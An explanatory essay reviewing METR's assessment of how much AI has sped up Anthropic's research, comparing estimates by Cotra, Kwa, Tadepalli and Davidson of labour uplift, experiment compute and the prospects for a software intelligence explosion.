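But there are still few data points. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and their scores differ by less than two points, so they are probably versions of the same models. If so, they add little to what the public models show about the trend.

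The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic's speedup may simply be the benefit of large-scale training on reasoning problems, a year after OpenAI saw the same benefit. He points out that OpenAI's progress on the public index also roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were not good enough to help much with research until long afterward. Anthropic's progress showed no such change until late 2025, so each company has had one doubling.

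This is a good explanation of why Anthropic sped up when it did, and METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025. It is less clear whether this also explains why progress was still fast a year later. METR thinks AI had become the main cause by then, but outsiders can't see most of METR's reasons.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

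So far, AI has mostly sped up research by helping people do it. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. This fits Anthropic's finding that AI led only about a quarter of the company's research work. However, researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further, and found no obvious one over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This may be METR's most important finding for the argument about takeoff, but it is also one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR examined.

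Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for future models and important intermediate measures of research speed. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

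That is a plausible reason, since a method that doubles the pace of research would be very valuable to a competitor. But readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Publishing everything might not settle the question, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR disclosed two possible conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities, so METR reached no conclusion about that.

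Anthropic's internal estimates were close to METR's. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Both organisations used the same internal data, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

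Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two as a warning threshold. The threshold is met if progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe.

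### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains why AI must have made researchers much more than twice as productive if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Her starting point is effective compute, which grows through both better software and larger training runs. Training compute didn't start growing faster, so software had to provide all of the acceleration. Let $s$ be software's share of progress before the acceleration and $G$ the overall speed-up. Software progress must then have sped up by a factor of

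$$x = \frac{G-(1-s)}{s}$$

When $G$ is 2, this is 3 if software used to provide half of progress and 2.5 if it used to provide two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it came from AI.

Cotra next considers how much labour it would take to make software progress two to three times faster. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so extra labour alone has a weaker effect. She assumes a Cobb–Douglas form in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so software progress is proportional to the square root of labour when compute stays on its old path. The speedup then takes four to nine times as much effective labour.

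The table follows the same steps for other values of the overall speed-up, with software providing between half and two-thirds of earlier progress.

| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

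A small change in METR's estimate therefore changes the labour estimate a lot. If the true speed-up is 1.4, which is the figure when all developers are included, researchers need to be only about three times as productive.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, while Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before. AI therefore has to provide increasing uplift just to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the uplift may have to be around tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

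The required increase in labour could easily be larger. Suppose that software has been improving 2.5 times as fast for six months. Researchers are now working on problems they would otherwise have reached nine months later, without the nine months of growth in staff and chips. At OpenAI's past growth rates of about 2.3 times a year for staff and 3.7 times for compute, AI would have to make up for that by multiplying labour by about 31 in total. If software had been improving that fast for only three months, the figure would be about 14. These numbers assume that the old growth in staff and compute was just enough to keep progress steady, and nobody knows whether it was. But they make it harder to believe that labour alone produced the doubling, unless AI has made Anthropic's researchers more productive than even they think.

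Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than ten people working in parallel. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much, however many people it hired.

### Should we believe the staff?

Cotra notes that her estimate of ten is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's employees report. In October they said, on average, that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But the figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

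People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Anthropic's staff have far more experience with AI agents than those developers had, so they are unlikely to be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, though they could still be wrong about by how much.

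Employees may also report how much faster AI makes them, when we want to know how much more valuable it makes their work. METR (2026) separated the two in a survey of AI use, defining value as what the respondent's team or leadership would find valuable. Someone might use an agent to build a diagram of all the tasks in a project in an hour instead of a week, but the diagram may be worth very little, and without AI nobody would have made it.

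The tasks people choose to give AI aren't typical of their work either. In an exploratory study, METR (2026) looked at 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff using Claude Code in January. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but covered only tasks for which people had chosen to use the agent. Someone could accurately report a gain of 12 times on such tasks even if their research as a whole sped up much less.

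Anthropic's earlier surveys had similar problems. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the small sample, question framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". After a later survey produced a median uplift of 4x, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it.

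Controlled experiments avoid most of these problems but measure something narrower. In METR's trial with the fine-tuning script, people worked about 1.8 times as fast with the newer model as with the older one. The trial covered only one task, which had a clear score, and didn't compare either speed with working without AI.

### An estimate from lines of code

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate uplift without asking anyone how productive they felt. Anthropic had reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helped with nothing else, and that the new code was as good as the old. In the Cobb–Douglas case, a researcher's total output then rises by

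$$U = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

The estimated uplift hardly depends on how easily coding and other work substitute for each other. If they are poor substitutes, AI must have made coding at least 23 times faster, and people now spend much of the time they save on other work. If they are good substitutes, AI has made coding only about five times faster, but people spend most of their day on it. In both cases, people produce eight times as much code and the uplift is nearly three.

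The quality of the code matters more. AI often uses more lines to do the same thing, and people write more code they don't need when code takes little effort to produce. Kwa's rough central estimate is that AI-written code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, which would mean real output rose only 4.4 times. The uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 after also allowing for AI helping less with the most important code. Kwa's overall guess is about 2.5, and some of his colleagues disagree.

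Kwa's calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps research. They may instead write more code because it has become fun or looks productive. In that case, the extra code is weaker evidence of its value than the formula implies.

His estimate is far below ten, but the two figures don't directly contradict each other. Kwa's covers only coding, and only up to the spring, while Cotra's covers all research work in October. Anthropic had better models by then, and AI was probably helping with more than code. Still, both estimates can be right only if the uplift grew about fourfold in roughly half a year. They would be easier to reconcile if something other than labour had provided part of the speed-up.

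### Tadepalli's case for experiment compute

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks much of the speedup came from experiment compute, the chips Anthropic uses to test ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not growth in experiment compute. If AI lets researchers produce many more ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them more compute for testing.

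Tadepalli borrows a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress depends on research labour $L$ and experiment compute $C$:

$$\text{Software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\, C^{0.45}$$

Suppose AI makes researchers $K$ times as productive and the company also multiplies experiment compute by $K$ in response. Software progress then speeds up by $K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55 per cent of this speedup and compute 45 per cent. METR credits AI with 80 per cent of the acceleration. Dividing that 80 per cent in the same proportions attributes 44 per cent of the total acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to compute. Other causes account for the remaining 20 per cent.

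To explain METR's result in this model, researchers would have to be about 5.3 times as productive if labour alone made software progress 2.5 times faster, even before ideas got harder to find. If compute had risen in step with labour, they would have to be only 2.5 times as productive, which happens to be Kwa's estimate.

Some of METR's interviews support Tadepalli's account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, quotes one Anthropic researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". If code used to be the bottleneck and compute now is, we would expect Anthropic to have moved chips towards experiments.

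Tadepalli's argument is weak in one respect: he works out what Anthropic had reason to do but has no direct evidence that the company did it. Extra compute for experiments has to come from new chips or from chips that train models and serve customers, and each further chip may cost more than the last. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would return to 80 per cent only if this cost rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute, which he finds implausible. He also thinks a leading company watches its use of compute too closely to have missed such an opportunity for a year.

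For him to be right, experiment compute would have to have grown faster after October 2025 than before, because Anthropic's computing budget was already growing quickly. The company could largely settle this by publishing how it has allocated compute since 2024, which would show whether the share for experiments rose when progress sped up. In September, Anthropic proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate compute.

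Part of the disagreement is about what counts as caused by AI. METR may have credited AI with the effects of the extra experiments because buying that compute would have made little sense without AI to supply the ideas. That is a reasonable way to explain why Anthropic sped up. But Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is better for assessing a software intelligence explosion, which depends on how much of the speed-up would remain without the extra chips.

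### What the loop looks like link by link

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He considers them only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that, since AI could take over all the research and still improve at a steady pace.

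To judge the second claim, Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links. Greater capability produces more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces greater capability.

He revises his view most on the link from capability to labour. A moderate rise in the capability index seems to have produced a large rise in useful labour. Cunningham and colleagues could estimate this link only roughly, and their estimate was somewhat below what self-sustaining progress needs. A tenfold increase in labour would suggest a much stronger link than they assumed, but a 2.5-fold increase would not.

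A shortage of experiment compute would hold progress back by limiting how much extra labour adds to effort. Davidson argues that extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without compute getting in the way, and that this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which speeding up only one input makes hardly any difference. He thinks bottlenecks that appear somewhat later are still plausible and were always the most plausible kind. Progress may also depend on algorithms that become useful only in larger training runs, and a company couldn't find or use those on fixed hardware.

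His argument depends on compute growth not having accelerated. METR's public findings support this for training compute, but Tadepalli objected sixteen days later that experiment compute may well have grown faster. If Tadepalli is right, both inputs sped up together, which is what someone with a strong bottleneck view would expect before a doubling. So the assessment counts against strong bottleneck views but doesn't quite rule them out.

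Davidson updates only a little on the link from effort to capability. Some of the recent speed-up came from an unusually productive period of research, particularly in reinforcement learning, so each unit of effort achieved more than he had expected. This evidence gets stronger if we doubt that AI did much to speed up research. Progress did get faster, and if extra labour doesn't explain it, better returns to effort might. (Extra experiment compute is another possible explanation, which would say little about either link.)

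He concludes that an explosion "could go either way". He is less confident of one than the forecasters at the AI Futures Project.

### The same doubling on fixed chips

Anthropic achieved its faster pace while its supply of chips was growing rapidly. If training runs had stayed the same size and Cotra's other assumptions held, better software alone would have produced progress at only 1.5 to 1.7 times the old overall rate. With fixed hardware, compute for experiments would also have stopped growing, so even this pace would be hard to maintain as ideas got harder to find.

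The doubling is also weak evidence of how much further extra labour could speed up progress. The table shows how much labour it takes to make software progress 2.5 times faster, as Cotra's reasoning requires, and then to double that speed. It uses Davidson's earlier formula for combining labour and compute, with equal weights, and assumes that extra labour caused all of the speed-up.

| Highest possible speed-up from labour alone | Labour for 2.5 times | Labour for 5 times |
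|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6.3 times | 25 times |
| 32 times | 7.7 times | 54 times |
| 5.7 times | 11 times | About 1,700 times |
| 2 times | Impossible | Impossible |

If labour made software progress 2.5 times faster, the bottom row is wrong. The other three rows require between 6 and 11 times as much labour, and current estimates of uplift are too rough to tell them apart. An 11-fold uplift is close to what Anthropic's staff report, so their answers are compatible with a fairly low ceiling. METR's finding of no foreseeable bottleneck doesn't rule out such a ceiling, because it covers a year in which Anthropic expects to keep adding chips.

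METR's data also can't yet show whether progress is still accelerating. Two straight lines, with the later one steeper, fit Anthropic's scores reasonably well. A one-time speed-up would produce this pattern, but the early part of an explosion could look much the same when there are only a few models to plot. Cotra's warning that superintelligence could be less than a year away comes from assuming that the acceleration compounds, which she calls a naive extrapolation.

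The next doubling would be better evidence than the last one of whether the speedup has a ceiling. Suppose AI makes Anthropic's researchers 50 times as productive while experiment compute follows its earlier trend. Without a ceiling, software progress should be about seven times as fast as before; with a ceiling of 5.7, it should be only about three and a half times as fast. Outsiders could distinguish these cases only if Anthropic published its experiment compute along with its benchmark scores.
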